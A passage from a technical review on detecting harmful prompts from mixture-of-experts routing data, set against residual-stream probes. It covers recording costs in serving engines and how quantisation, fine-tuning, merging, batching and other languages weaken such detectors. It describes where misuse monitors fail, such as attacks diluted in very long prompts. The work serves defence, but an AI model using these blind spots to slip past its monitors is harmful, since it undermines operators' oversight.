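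Routing records also usually cover every layer. Ye and colleagues found that the directions that control routing change from layer to layer, so a signal that has no effect on one router may affect another. In *Beyond the Previous Layer*, Li, Tahara and Sei (2026) predicted a router's logits in OLMoE from the experts selected in earlier layers. Selections in the preceding layer explained 60% of the variation, and those in the preceding eleven layers explained 67%. In a second model, JetMoE, using four layers instead of one raised the explained variation by 14 and 21 percentage points at the two depths they tested. Earlier selections therefore contain some information that the preceding layer's selections don't. Probes can also read several layers, so this is an advantage only over single-layer probes.

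The last point in routing's favour, a lower risk of overfitting because there are fewer features, doesn't hold for every model. For gpt-oss-20b, an expert-load vector has 768 entries, compared with 2,880 for the residual stream at one layer. But for Kimi K3, the load vector has 82,432 entries, compared with 7,168 for the residual stream. Developers can also compress the residual stream before training a probe on it, so a small feature count isn't unique to routing.

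### The closest head-to-head

The best direct comparison comes from research on reasoning models, which write out long solutions before answering. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026) asked in *Routes of Reasoning* whether routing shows what kind of step a model is writing. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B write 330 solutions to mathematics problems and split them into 78,955 short segments. A language model labelled each one as planning, execution, restatement, fact, reflection or conclusion.

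They then trained linear probes to predict a single token's label from either its 128 router logits or its 2,048-number residual stream. Both kinds of probe used the same tokens, the same training and test problems, and the same amount of tuning. The score is macro-F1, the average F1 score across the six labels.

| Input to the probe | Features | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the commonest label | 0 | 0.096 |
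| Router logits, best layer | 128 | 0.608 |
| Residual stream, best layer | 2,048 | 0.658 |
| Router logits, nine layers | 1,152 | 0.659 |
| Residual stream, nine layers, compressed | 1,152 | 0.657 |

At a single layer, the residual-stream probe scores five points higher than the router-logit probe, as expected from the algebra. But the router logits keep most of the signal even though they reflect only about 6% of the residual stream's directions, so the information must be spread over many correlated directions. With nine layers, the router-logit probe matches the residual-stream probe. The nine-layer residual-stream probe does no better than the single-layer one, which suggests that the best layer contains nearly everything a linear probe can extract.

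Wang and colleagues also checked for the vocabulary problem that complicates RouteScan's results. For whole segments, with the same neighbouring context, router features scored 0.709, compared with 0.624 for a classifier on the model's input embeddings (the vectors that represent each token before any layer processes it) and 0.566 for one that counted words. So in this task, routing contains a good deal of information beyond the words themselves.

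Results for the experts actually selected are less encouraging. A probe on the share of tokens each expert received, taken from four layers, scored 0.701 on new solutions from a dataset it had trained on and 0.561 on other subjects, such as code or science. These shares are similar to the expert-load vectors that a detector like RouteScan uses, so routing detectors may also do worse on harmful requests about unfamiliar subjects.

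These results may not carry over to harmful prompts, for two reasons. First, planning and checking are kinds of work the model does, and different kinds of work would naturally use different experts. A user's intent to cause harm is a fact about the user, and it may have much less influence on which experts the model uses. Second, the labels in these results change from sentence to sentence, while a harm detector has to classify a whole prompt.

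*RouteVerify* (Du, Rossi and Hu, 2026), a study of reasoning errors, points to another difference between routing and residual-stream activations. It used 290 pairs of mathematical solutions, each with one correct solution and one that had just gone wrong. Probes on router logits distinguished correct from erroneous steps with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.88 in eight of nine MoE models.

Du and colleagues then asked each model to judge a step while they replaced part of its internal state with the state from another problem. When they replaced the residual stream at one layer, eight of the nine models leaned more towards "incorrect" if the replacement came from an erroneous step than if it came from a correct one. Replacing the router logits at one layer produced no such difference in any model, and replacing them at every layer produced it in only one.

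Replacing the residual stream also swaps far more information than replacing the router logits, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. It does suggest that routing can correlate with a property even when the model's own judgement depends on that property through other channels. A detector needs only the correlation, but in that case there is less reason to expect it to hold in unfamiliar conditions.

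### What probes achieve on misuse

Research on probes for misuse is much more advanced than research on routing, and its findings about averaging apply directly to expert-load vectors. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) trained linear probes on the internal state of a model from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet family, using about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about building biological weapons. The harmful test prompts were about 4,000 disguised versions of dangerous questions and 2,500 prompts that human testers had used to get harmful answers from other Claude models. The harmless test prompts included many that merely sound dangerous.

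The best linear probes scored between two separate classifiers made from smaller language models, one that needed about 2% of the main model's computation and one that needed about 9%. The score was the area under the detection curve between false-positive rates of 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale.

The result depended heavily on how the probe combined the tokens. A probe on the average of all the token vectors did worse than the smallest classifier they tested, which needed 0.6% of the main model's computation. One of the best probes instead scored each token and kept a running average that favours recent tokens:

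average_t = 0.5 × score_t + 0.5 × average_{t−1}.

Its final score is the highest value this average reaches. If three consecutive tokens in a 100-token prompt score 0.9 and the rest score 0, the plain average is 0.027, which looks harmless. The running average rises to 0.45, 0.675 and then 0.79 over those three tokens, so the final score, 0.79, reflects the suspicious passage.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* applies a linear probe to all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 at once. Training averages the probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so one odd token has little influence. Anthropic's researchers evaluated the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set the threshold so that the probe would block 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks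 succeeded, nearly as few as with a separate classifier built from a complete language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Probes on fewer layers let more attacks through.

This probe also monitors the model's answer as it is generated, when a disguised request may become obvious. A routing detector that must classify the prompt at the end of prefill lacks that advantage. The attacks came from a fixed collection, so the 1.4% doesn't measure resistance to someone targeting this probe specifically.

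Kramár and colleagues give the clearest picture of what can go wrong. They built probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on long ones, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly harmless code. The table compares three probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier.

| Detector | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed | Known jailbreaks missed |
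|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.01% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% |

The plain average misses almost every attack in a long prompt because the harmful tokens are a small fraction of the total. Taking the highest running average fixes this, but a prompt with hundreds of thousands of tokens has many chances for a harmless passage to score high by accident. The selected probe mostly avoids both errors. It passes each token's vector through a small neural network, computes a weighted average over every window of ten tokens, and takes the highest average.

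An expert-load vector is also a plain average over tokens. A harmful request of 50 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 would supply less than 0.01% of the selections, so RouteScan would probably miss it for the same reason the simplest linear probe does. Lv and colleagues tested their detector only on short requests and jailbreaks. A detector with access to the routing trace could score short windows, as the better probes do, but it would have to track token order and could no longer work from pooled GPU measurements.

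*PGuard* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, gives the best evidence about probes on models known to be mixtures of experts. Its detector reads the residual stream at several layers and learns how much weight to give each layer for each token. The simplest version scores each token separately, and two others also keep a summary of the preceding text. The table shows average F1 scores over several benchmarks for the version that uses running averages, on four Qwen models.

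| Model | Type | Harmful text prompts | Jailbreaks | Cyber and weapons requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Dense | 0.827 | 0.946 | 0.747 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Dense | 0.836 | 0.939 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | MoE | 0.832 | 0.957 | 0.807 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | MoE | 0.835 | 0.939 | 0.812 |

The detector works about as well on MoE models as on dense ones, so MoE models don't seem to need their own detection method. On harmful text prompts, its scores are close to the 0.834 reached by Qwen3Guard-Stream, a separate safety model with 8 billion parameters.

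False alarms are a weakness here too. On the two smaller models, the three versions of PGuard flagged between 6% and 16% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and OR-Bench, averaged over the two benchmarks. They also flagged 7% to 10% of WildChat prompts, although some of those may have been harmful.

Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes the models as mixtures of experts, so Kramár and colleagues' probe results are also evidence about MoE models. It is unclear whether Cunningham and colleagues' results on Claude are too, because they withhold the model's architecture for commercial reasons.

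These scores aren't directly comparable with RouteScan's AUROCs of 0.919 to 0.999, so they don't show that routing is better. RouteScan's harmless prompts were keyword-swapped rewrites, while the probes were tested on prompts that experts had chosen for their resemblance to attacks, or on long stretches of real code. The measures and thresholds also differed.

### Does routing add anything to a probe?

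A provider that already has a probe needs to know whether routing data would catch harmful prompts that the probe misses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes one useful addition to a probe, a small external classifier. When Anthropic's researchers averaged the two scores, fewer attacks succeeded than with either alone. Combining two external classifiers helped less. The probe's and the classifier's scores were less correlated than those of the two external classifiers, so the probe and the classifier made more independent errors.

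Routing is less likely than an external classifier to add information to a probe, because the router works from the same vector as the probe, while the classifier is a separate model that processes the text in its own way. If a probe already reads every layer, routing can only put information the probe already has into a more convenient form.

The nearest test of such a combination is InnerExpert, the detector of made-up answers in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*. Besides routing, it uses summaries of the residual stream and of attention. Its routing signals include

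- router entropy, which is high when the router spreads its scores over many experts
- each expert's share of the selections so far, weighted by the router's scores
- the effective number of experts, 1 / Σ u_i², where u_i is expert i's share.

For OLMoE, 1,024 of the detector's 1,360 features are expert shares. The table shows the AUROC for whole answers, averaged over five sets of questions.

| Signal | Comes from routing | OLMoE | Gemma 4 26B |
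|---|---|---|---|
| Router entropy | Yes | 0.565 | 0.327 |
| Effective number of experts | Yes | 0.685 | 0.784 |
| Expert entropy | Yes | 0.613 | 0.884 |
| Residual-stream summary | No | 0.817 | 0.722 |
| Attention summary | No | 0.748 | 0.799 |
| InnerExpert, all signals | Partly | 0.882 | 0.912 |
| HaluNet, a rival detector | No | 0.851 | 0.901 |

Expert entropy, a routing signal that appears to measure how evenly the model has used its experts, does nearly as well on its own as the whole detector in Gemma 4. In OLMoE it is weak, and the residual-stream summary is the best single signal. Made-up answers go with high router entropy in OLMoE but low router entropy in Gemma 4. A developer would have to retrain such a detector for each model.

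The full detector beats each signal alone, but this doesn't show that routing contributed, because the paper doesn't report results for the full detector without its routing signals. HaluNet allows a rough comparison, since it uses the residual stream and the model's output probabilities but no routing data. It comes within 0.03 of InnerExpert on OLMoE and about 0.01 on Gemma 4. HaluNet also differs in other ways, so even that small gap may have nothing to do with routing. The residual-stream summary in the table is a single number per layer, and a probe trained on the full vector might well have done better.

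The design of the training data raises another doubt. For each question, the researchers generated one answer with a supporting passage in the prompt and one without. For Gemma 4, 85% of the answers without the passage contained made-up content, compared with 13% of the answers with it. A detector that recognised only whether the prompt included the passage would have an AUROC of about 0.86 on those data. Routing might be good at recognising the presence of the passage, much as RouteScan might be good at recognising alarming words. For OLMoE, the problem is that only about 20 of 400 answers in three of the five test sets were free of made-up content, so a few answers can shift the result.

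### An experiment that would settle it

A fair comparison on harmful prompts would hold the model, the prompts and the token positions fixed and change only the features. An open model such as gpt-oss-20b would do, because Lv and colleagues have already tested RouteScan on it. Researchers would record everything in a single pass and train the same kind of linear classifier, with the same tuning, on each of these inputs:

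| Input, averaged over the prompt's tokens | Features | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Expert loads, all 24 layers | 768 | A routing detector in its usual form |
| Router logits, all 24 layers | 768 | Measures what selection discards |
| Residual stream, best layer | 2,880 | A standard probe |
| Residual stream, all 24 layers, compressed | 768 | A probe with the same coverage and size |
| Expert loads and compressed residual stream | 1,536 | Tests whether routing adds anything |

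The compressed probe matters most, because without it routing might win only by using 24 layers instead of one. The combined input also needs a control, since extra features can change a classifier's accuracy regardless of what they contain. Researchers could give each prompt the expert loads of another randomly chosen prompt and check that the improvement disappears. Yang and colleagues' routing detector for vision-language models uses the final token instead of the average, so researchers should repeat the whole comparison that way too.

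Labzin and colleagues' factorisation allows a quick preliminary test. At each layer, researchers can split h into the part that affects routing, U Uᵀ h, and the remainder, h − U Uᵀ h, and train a probe on each. If the probe on the routing part is nearly as accurate as one trained on all of h, the router's few directions contain most of the harm signal. If it is much less accurate, no linear detector on that layer's relative logits can match the probe on all of h. The test requires no new detector, and researchers could run it on any open MoE model with labelled prompts.

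Researchers need enough test prompts to detect a modest improvement. Suppose that, at the same false-positive rate, 4% of harmful prompts are caught only by the combined detector and 2% only by the probe. The combined detector's detection rate is then two percentage points higher. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing that difference from chance variation, researchers would need about 1,200 harmful prompts, six times as many as in the standard HarmBench set.

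Training each classifier on 50, 200, 1,000 and 5,000 prompts per class would help explain any advantage for routing. An advantage that appears only with small training sets would suggest that the residual-stream probe is overfitting. If the advantage persisted at 5,000 prompts per class, the router's nonlinear selection of experts would be a more likely cause, and a small neural network on the residual stream could probably match the routing classifier.

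## How cheap is it to collect and score routing data?

The model produces routing data anyway, and scoring it takes very little arithmetic. The main overhead is getting the data out of the serving system, which slowed models by about 2% to 3.5% in published measurements. Linear residual-stream probes also take very little compute, so routing is the easier option mainly for operators who already record it and for auditors who have no access to the residual stream.

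### Computing and scoring the signal

For each token, Kimi K3 compares a vector of 7,168 numbers with 896 experts in each of 92 layers, which takes about 590 million multiplications. K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, according to SGLang, an open-source serving engine. Each parameter accounts for roughly one multiplication, so routing makes up about 0.6% of the model's total. K3 does these multiplications anyway to route tokens, so a detector doesn't add any of them.

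Scoring takes far less computation than running the model. RouteScan has 864 features for gpt-oss-20b, so its final score takes at most 864 multiplications per prompt. Preparing the features takes somewhat more work, because the detector has to count 96 expert selections per token and then compute the layer statistics. The model performs billions of multiplications for every token. For K3, RouteScan would have 82,800 features, and its final score would still take less than a millionth of the model's work on a single token.

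A linear probe on one layer of gpt-oss-20b takes 2,880 multiplications per token, and a probe on all 24 layers takes 69,120. Even the larger probe adds less than 0.01% to the model's computation, which is too little to be a reason to prefer routing.

### What serving software exports

Serving engines export expert selections for reinforcement learning, because the program that generates a model's answers and the one that trains the model on them sometimes select different experts for the same token. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposed rollout routing replay, which records the selections during generation and reuses them in training. Several developers have since adopted this method.

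With the export switched on, each response from vLLM includes an array of expert IDs for the prompt and another for the generated text. The arrays have an entry for every token, layer and selected expert, and each entry is a 16-bit integer. vLLM's documentation gives the example of a model with 40 MoE layers that selects 22 experts per token. Its record takes up

40 × 22 × 2 bytes = 1,760 bytes per token,

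or 176 kB for a 100-token prompt. Over the web interface, vLLM sends the IDs as text. At four or five characters per ID, the same record grows to about 400 kB.

Other systems use more space than they need. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a training system built on SGLang that uses 32-bit expert IDs. For a model with 60 layers and eight selected experts per layer, a 32,000-token sequence produces about 60 MB of routing data. *EPIC* (2026) found that a modified version of vLLM with 32-bit IDs needed four times as much memory as a compressed format. One byte per ID is enough for a model with up to 256 experts per layer, though not for K3.

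The next table compares the size of routing data and residual-stream data for a 1,000-token prompt, with every number stored in 16 bits.

| Data stored for a 1,000-token prompt | gpt-oss-20b | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert IDs, all layers | 192 kB | 2.9 MB |
| Router logits, all layers | 1.5 MB | 165 MB |
| Residual stream, one layer | 5.8 MB | 14.3 MB |
| Expert-load vector, all layers | 1.5 kB | 165 kB |
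| Residual stream, one layer, averaged over tokens | 5.8 kB | 14.3 kB |
| A detector's final score | 2 bytes | 2 bytes |

For gpt-oss-20b, the expert IDs take 192 bytes per token, 30 times less than the 5,760 bytes for one residual vector. For K3, the IDs are only about five times smaller than a residual vector, because K3 has more layers and selects more experts in each. K3's router logits take more than ten times as much space as a residual vector. A detector that uses logits would also need its own recording code, because vLLM's feature exports only the IDs.

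Routing data can lose its size advantage over the residual stream once the operator averages over the prompt. K3's expert-load vector is more than ten times the size of an averaged residual vector from one layer. An operator who can modify the serving software doesn't have to export either, because the server can compute the score and send only that number. Routing data is therefore compact mainly compared with exporting the residual stream token by token, which a provider running its own probe doesn't need to do.

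### What recording costs in practice

vLLM's documentation puts the loss of throughput at about 2%, measured on random text with 1,024 tokens in the prompt and 1,024 in the answer. The method is designed to keep the GPU busy. Each MoE layer writes its selections into a buffer that vLLM has already reserved in GPU memory, which takes about 14 MB in the 40-layer example. After each pass through the model, vLLM copies the buffer to ordinary memory while the GPU works on the next pass, and then sorts the rows by request.

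Most of the 2% overhead comes from writing the selections into the buffer at every layer. An operator who needs only expert loads could add up the counts on the GPU and transfer much less data, but this might not save much time. The overhead can also exceed 2% for operators who use asynchronous scheduling, which prepares the next batch before the current one has finished. The export does not work with that feature, so they have to turn it off.

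Measurements from reinforcement learning are similar. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) recorded routes while training a 122-billion-parameter model and kept the overhead during generation below 3%. Ma and colleagues ran ten training steps on Qwen3-30B-A3B with and without their method and found that it increased the time per token by 3.45%.

The 3.45% delay covers the complete training loop, which includes recording the routes, moving them to the training program and reusing them there. A detector would not need the last two steps. However, the loop also includes time spent on training, so any slowdown in generation would be a larger percentage of generation time alone. If generation took half of the total time and recording caused the whole delay, generation would have slowed by about 7%. Ma and colleagues do not report the delays in generation and training separately.

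A 2% slowdown is small, but it amounts to about as much computation as running one of the separate classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues compared with their probes. That classifier reads the text and needs no access to the model's internals. A provider that would have to turn on recording just for a routing detector could instead use the same computation to run a small text classifier.

Individual requests can also have long delays that average throughput doesn't show. In *[Session R3] Add routed_experts_start_len for absolute routing slice control*, a change to SGLang's code, the developer ByronHsu (2026) timed the work the server does when a request finishes. The test used Kimi K2 on eight GPUs, with nearly all of each prompt already in the cache.

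| Prompt length | Routes for the whole conversation | Routes for new tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 7.8 ms | 0.65 ms |
| 8,192 tokens | 14.2 ms | 0.86 ms |
| 32,768 tokens | 121 ms | 1.9 ms |

At the longest length, collecting the IDs took 30 ms, and most of the remaining time went to packaging and sending about 60 MB of data. In a production training run, such transfers caused pauses of about a second. The GPUs had to stay in step, so one slow request held up the whole batch. Users of a chat service would notice pauses like these more than a 2% loss of throughput.

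The change lets the caller ask only for routes after a given position, which removes nearly all of the delay. This suits a detector based on expert loads, because the operator can keep a running total of the counts for a conversation and add the counts from each new message.

### Caching routes and acting on them in time

Serving engines keep the attention data for tokens they have processed in the KV cache. When a new request begins with the same text, the engine reuses that data and the model processes only the tokens that follow. The router doesn't run on the cached tokens, so a detector receives no new expert selections for them.

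Ma and colleagues solve this by saving the expert IDs together with the KV cache. The same tokens in the same context should produce the same selections, so the engine can reuse the saved IDs. In their set-up, the engine saves eight IDs per token in each layer, compared with 1,024 numbers of attention data, so the routes need only 1/128 as much space. A server whose eight GPUs each set aside 40 GB for the KV cache would need 2.5 GB of ordinary memory for the routes.

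vLLM instead fills the cached positions with −1. This matters little for a system prompt that every request shares, since it says nothing about the individual user. But in a long conversation, the missing rows could include the user's earlier messages, so the operator would have to save those counts separately. vLLM also discards the routes recorded so far when it interrupts a request to make room for others. NVIDIA's *Router Replay* notes that vLLM occasionally returns fewer rows than expected for other requests too. A detector needs a rule for such cases, such as falling back on a text classifier when too many rows are missing.

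A more serious limitation for blocking harmful requests is that vLLM returns the routes only when the request has finished. A detector outside the engine could still flag the request for review or hold back the answer, but it would be too late to stop the model from generating it. To prevent that, the operator could run the detector inside the engine, or request a single token first, check the prompt's routes, and then send the full request. The second method delays every request, though the full request can reuse most of the cached prompt.

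### Hardware profiling and shared batches

RouteScan measures GPU activity instead of exporting expert IDs. Lv and colleagues used Nsight, NVIDIA's profiling software, to record the number of threads in each launch of a kernel, a program that runs on the GPU. When they compared thread counts with tokens per expert, they used an identification number to match each launch to the software's own record.

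They report neither how much the profiler slowed the model nor how many requests the GPU processed at once. The second omission matters more, because the method assumes that the provider can measure each request separately. Commercial servers normally process many users' requests together. An expert then handles tokens from all of them, and the thread count reflects only the total,

n_{l,e} = n_{l,e}(request 1) + n_{l,e}(request 2) + … + n_{l,e}(request R).

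The profiler cannot measure how much each request contributed. vLLM's buffer also mixes tokens from different requests, but the software tracks which row belongs to which request, so it can separate them.

A regulator could still try to detect whether a batch contains a harmful prompt, but the signal would be much weaker. Suppose R prompts of equal length share a batch and a linear detector scores their combined loads. One harmful prompt raises the batch's score by only 1/R as much as it would raise its own. Random variation between prompts also shrinks, but only by a factor of √R, so the separation between batches with and without a harmful prompt falls by the same factor. For a detector with normally distributed scores and an AUROC of 0.98 on single prompts, this gives the following results.

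| Prompts in the batch | AUROC for detecting one harmful prompt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 0.70 |
| 64 | 0.60 |

Even a correct flag would not show which user sent the harmful prompt. Real batches are also messier, because they can mix prompts of very different lengths with tokens the model is generating for other users.

Lv and colleagues' measurements also depend on each expert having its own kernel launches. Faster serving software often combines a layer's experts into one fused kernel, as vLLM does. The size of that launch would probably reveal the layer's total work but not each expert's share.

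A provider could get separate measurements by processing audited prompts one at a time, but it would lose the efficiency of batching. To limit that loss, it could rerun a random 1% of prompts on a separate machine, which would add about 1% to its prefill computation. That sample would be enough to estimate how common harmful requests are, but not to catch each one.

### Who would save money by using routing?

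Developers who train MoE models with reinforcement learning may already have most of the software needed to collect routing data. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes packing vLLM's routing record with the rest of the generated data, so the record needs no separate transfer. NVIDIA's Dynamo serving software offers expert IDs as an optional response field. For these developers, trying out a routing detector on existing logs would require almost no work beyond labelling the prompts.

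But those logs cover training, not ordinary users' requests. NVIDIA's training software leaves routing replay off by default, and *Miles v0.1* left it off in its largest demonstration. To monitor users, a developer would have to turn on recording in the public service, accept the slowdown, and protect any stored traces as carefully as the prompts.

An auditor who is not allowed to see the prompts or the residual stream has fewer alternatives, so a routing record could be worthwhile even if it takes substantial resources to collect. The honest, cooperative provider that Lv and colleagues assume could probably supply one more easily by counting expert selections in software than by profiling hardware. It would hand over one load vector per request, which takes 1.5 kB for gpt-oss-20b and remains accurate when requests share a batch. Profiling would have a clearer advantage if the auditor could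 take the measurements without relying on the provider's software, but Lv and colleagues did not test this.

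## Does a routing detector keep working when the model, the hardware or the traffic changes?

A routing detector probably needs regular maintenance to keep working. Rounding differences between serving systems should matter little to a detector that pools expert loads. But compressing, fine-tuning or merging a model can change many expert selections. Prompts in other languages or of unusual length also produce different expert loads, even when the model stays the same.

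No published study appears to have trained a routing detector on one version of a model and tested it on another. The evidence therefore shows how much routing changes, but not how many more errors a detector would make as a result.

### Tiny differences can flip an expert

Because a router keeps only the top k experts, a small change in its scores can change which experts run. In the four-expert example near the start, the router gave expert 2 a logit of 1.0 and expert 4 a logit of 0.9 for the word "work". If expert 2's logit fell by 0.06 and expert 4's rose by 0.06, the router would select expert 4 instead of expert 2. Logits change slightly in ordinary use because computers round numbers, and the rounding error in a sum depends on the order in which the software adds the numbers. A different GPU, software version or batch size can change that order.

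Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, derives a rule for how often small errors change a model's top choice of next token. The same reasoning should apply roughly to the last expert selected and the first one left out:

share of choices that flip ≈ (density of gaps near zero) × (average change in the gap) / 2.

The formula divides by two because only about half of the changes narrow the gap. If gaps were spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, their density would be 2, and an average change of 0.02 would flip about 2% of choices. Some gaps are always close to zero, so even very small errors flip a few expert choices.

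Ma and colleagues measured such flips by having Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in SGLang and then processing the same text in Megatron, a program for training models. The two programs selected different experts for about 10% of router decisions (one token at one layer). Across the model's 48 layers, 94% of tokens had a difference in at least one layer, and the average token had differences in about six.

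Repeated runs of the same program can also differ. When Ma and colleagues processed the same text twice in Megatron, the KL divergence between the output probabilities of the two runs was 0.00084, compared with 0.0015 between the two programs. (KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is 0 if they are identical.) Ma and colleagues do not report how many experts changed between the repeated runs. In *Launch-Bound and Substitutable*, Sakthivel, Wu and colleagues (2026) found no differences between repeated runs in their set-up, so this kind of variation depends on the software.

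A detector that relies on exact traces would be affected most, since almost every token's path through the layers changes somewhere. Pooled counts change much less. Qwen3 selects 8 of 128 experts per token at each layer, so a 200-token prompt produces 1,600 selections per layer. If 10% of routing decisions swap one expert, 20 of those selections, or 1.25%, move to a different expert. Some of these moves cancel out, because one token may switch from expert A to expert B while another does the reverse.

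If the swaps are random, they typically change an expert's count by about 0.6 tokens. The average count is 12.5, so the error is about 4%. For a 2,000-token prompt, the error would fall to about 1.4%. But if a software change consistently shifts tokens toward certain experts, the swaps add up instead of cancelling, and longer prompts don't reduce the percentage error.

### Different GPUs and compressed models

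RouteScan performed similarly on two types of GPU, but its results don't show that a detector trained on one type works on the other. The largest gap was for Qwen1.5-MoE on AdvBench, where Lv and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.989 on the RTX A6000 and 0.964 on the RTX 5880. The AUROC was higher on the RTX 5880 in 11 of the 16 comparisons.

Lv and colleagues trained and calibrated a separate detector for each combination of model and GPU, so their results show that the method works on both types of GPU. They did not test whether a detector trained on one type works unchanged on the other.

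Providers also quantise models, which means storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Sakthivel and colleagues ran 100 prompts through three models at 16 bits and again at 8 and 4 bits. The table shows how many of a token's selected experts changed per layer, on average.

| Model | Experts selected | Changed at 8 bits | Changed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
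| OLMoE | 8 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 | 0.32 | 0.80 |

For Qwen3, the 4-bit figure means that 10% of all selections changed, about eight times the share in the rounding example above. In OLMoE, nearly all the changes involved the experts ranked eighth and ninth, which have the closest scores.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) found larger changes with a different 4-bit method. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, at least one of the eight selected experts changed for 87% of tokens, and the top-ranked expert changed for 31%. The routers were not compressed, but their inputs changed because compression affected earlier parts of the model. When Sakthivel and colleagues left OLMoE's routers uncompressed, routing changes fell by only 20%. A provider therefore can't keep routing fixed just by leaving the routers uncompressed.

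### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on new examples, and it can change the routing of harmful prompts even when the new examples are harmless. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, measured this drift at the last token of harmful requests from JailbreakBench. If p_i is the router's weight for expert i before fine-tuning and q_i the weight afterwards, the drift is the KL divergence

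d = Σ_i p_i ln(p_i / q_i).

The drift grew as OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite were fine-tuned, both on 5,500 ordinary instructions and on 5,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 500 harmful examples. It grew more when the data included harmful examples. In OLMoE, it was much larger in the later layers.

This measure doesn't show how many selections changed. If the weights for three experts go from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.35, 0.25), the drift is 0.02, but a router that selects two experts still selects the same two. This change could affect a detector that uses router logits, but not one that uses expert loads.

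In their main experiments, Kim and colleagues trained only small additions to the attention layers, which in OLMoE amounted to 0.015% of the model's parameters. *Router Prior Bias* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that some fine-tuning software, such as Unsloth, doesn't train the routers at all. Leaving the routers untrained doesn't keep routing fixed, because changes elsewhere in the model still alter the routers' inputs, as they do with compression.

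Kim and colleagues' method, SafeMoE, penalizes the drift for 100 harmful instructions. By default, it applies the penalty once per pass through the training data, which lengthens training by about 2%. Kim and colleagues measured the share of JailbreakBench requests that got an unsafe answer.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After harmful fine-tuning | With SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0% | 62% | 5% |
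| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3% | 49% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0% | 70% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2% | 84% | 7% |

The fine-tuning data for gpt-oss-20b contained only harmful examples. The penalty restored most of the models' safety. In OLMoE, it also greatly reduced the drift.

Kim and colleagues did not test whether the penalty would keep a detector working. The penalty applies only to the last token of each harmful instruction, so it might help a detector that reads that token, such as the one Yang and colleagues built for vision-language models, more than one that pools all tokens. It also doesn't constrain the routing of harmless prompts, so the detector could still raise more false alarms.

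### Routing can change while behaviour stays the same

A model's routing can change without its behaviour changing. In *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied models made by merging the weights of several specialised models without further training. They tested three families of MoE model with two merging methods each. Between 27% and 54% of the merged models' expert sets (the experts selected for one token at one layer) differed from those in the specialised model.

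For 78% to 97% of the changed sets, the new router inputs alone changed the selection, while the new router weights alone did not. The researchers then gave the merged model's experts the same input and compared the layer's output under the old and new selections. The average cosine similarity was between 0.90 and 0.98, where 1 means the outputs point in the same direction. Random selections with the same number of experts in common gave similarities 0.11 to 0.15 lower.

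Restoring the old routes brought no reliable gain on the tasks tested. Routing can still matter, though, because when the router scores in all 16 layers of OLMoE were deliberately scrambled, restoring the correct routes raised accuracy by 27 to 33 percentage points.

Sakthivel and colleagues found something similar for compression. They ran OLMoE with its original weights but forced it to use the 4-bit model's expert selections. This reproduced only 2.7% of the quality loss from compression. Compression mostly changed which experts were selected in the lowest ranks, and these usually contribute little to the output.

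Expert loads don't reflect an expert's rank, so the detector's input can change substantially while the model's answers hardly change. A provider that tests only the answers after an update might not notice that its detector has stopped working.

### New languages

Language affects routing more than subject matter does. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran translations of the same passages through four MoE models, including gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They averaged the router's weights over each passage and compared the average with the English version's. Routing differed most from English in the early and late layers and least in the middle ones. For languages that a model understood poorly, such as Bambara, routing differed throughout the model.

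The differences were smaller between English texts on mathematics, medicine and general subjects. In *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) found the same layer pattern in Qwen3-30B-A3B using expert-selection counts, which are close to what RouteScan measures. Related languages, such as Russian and Ukrainian, had similar routing.

A detector trained only on English cannot learn which routing differences come from language. Its weights for experts that mainly process Swahili, for example, would reflect only the few English tokens those experts received. It could then flag harmless Swahili prompts or miss harmful ones. Bandarkar and colleagues found that non-English tokens use a narrower set of experts in the last layers, so RouteScan's layer statistics could add to these errors. Lv and colleagues do not report results by language.

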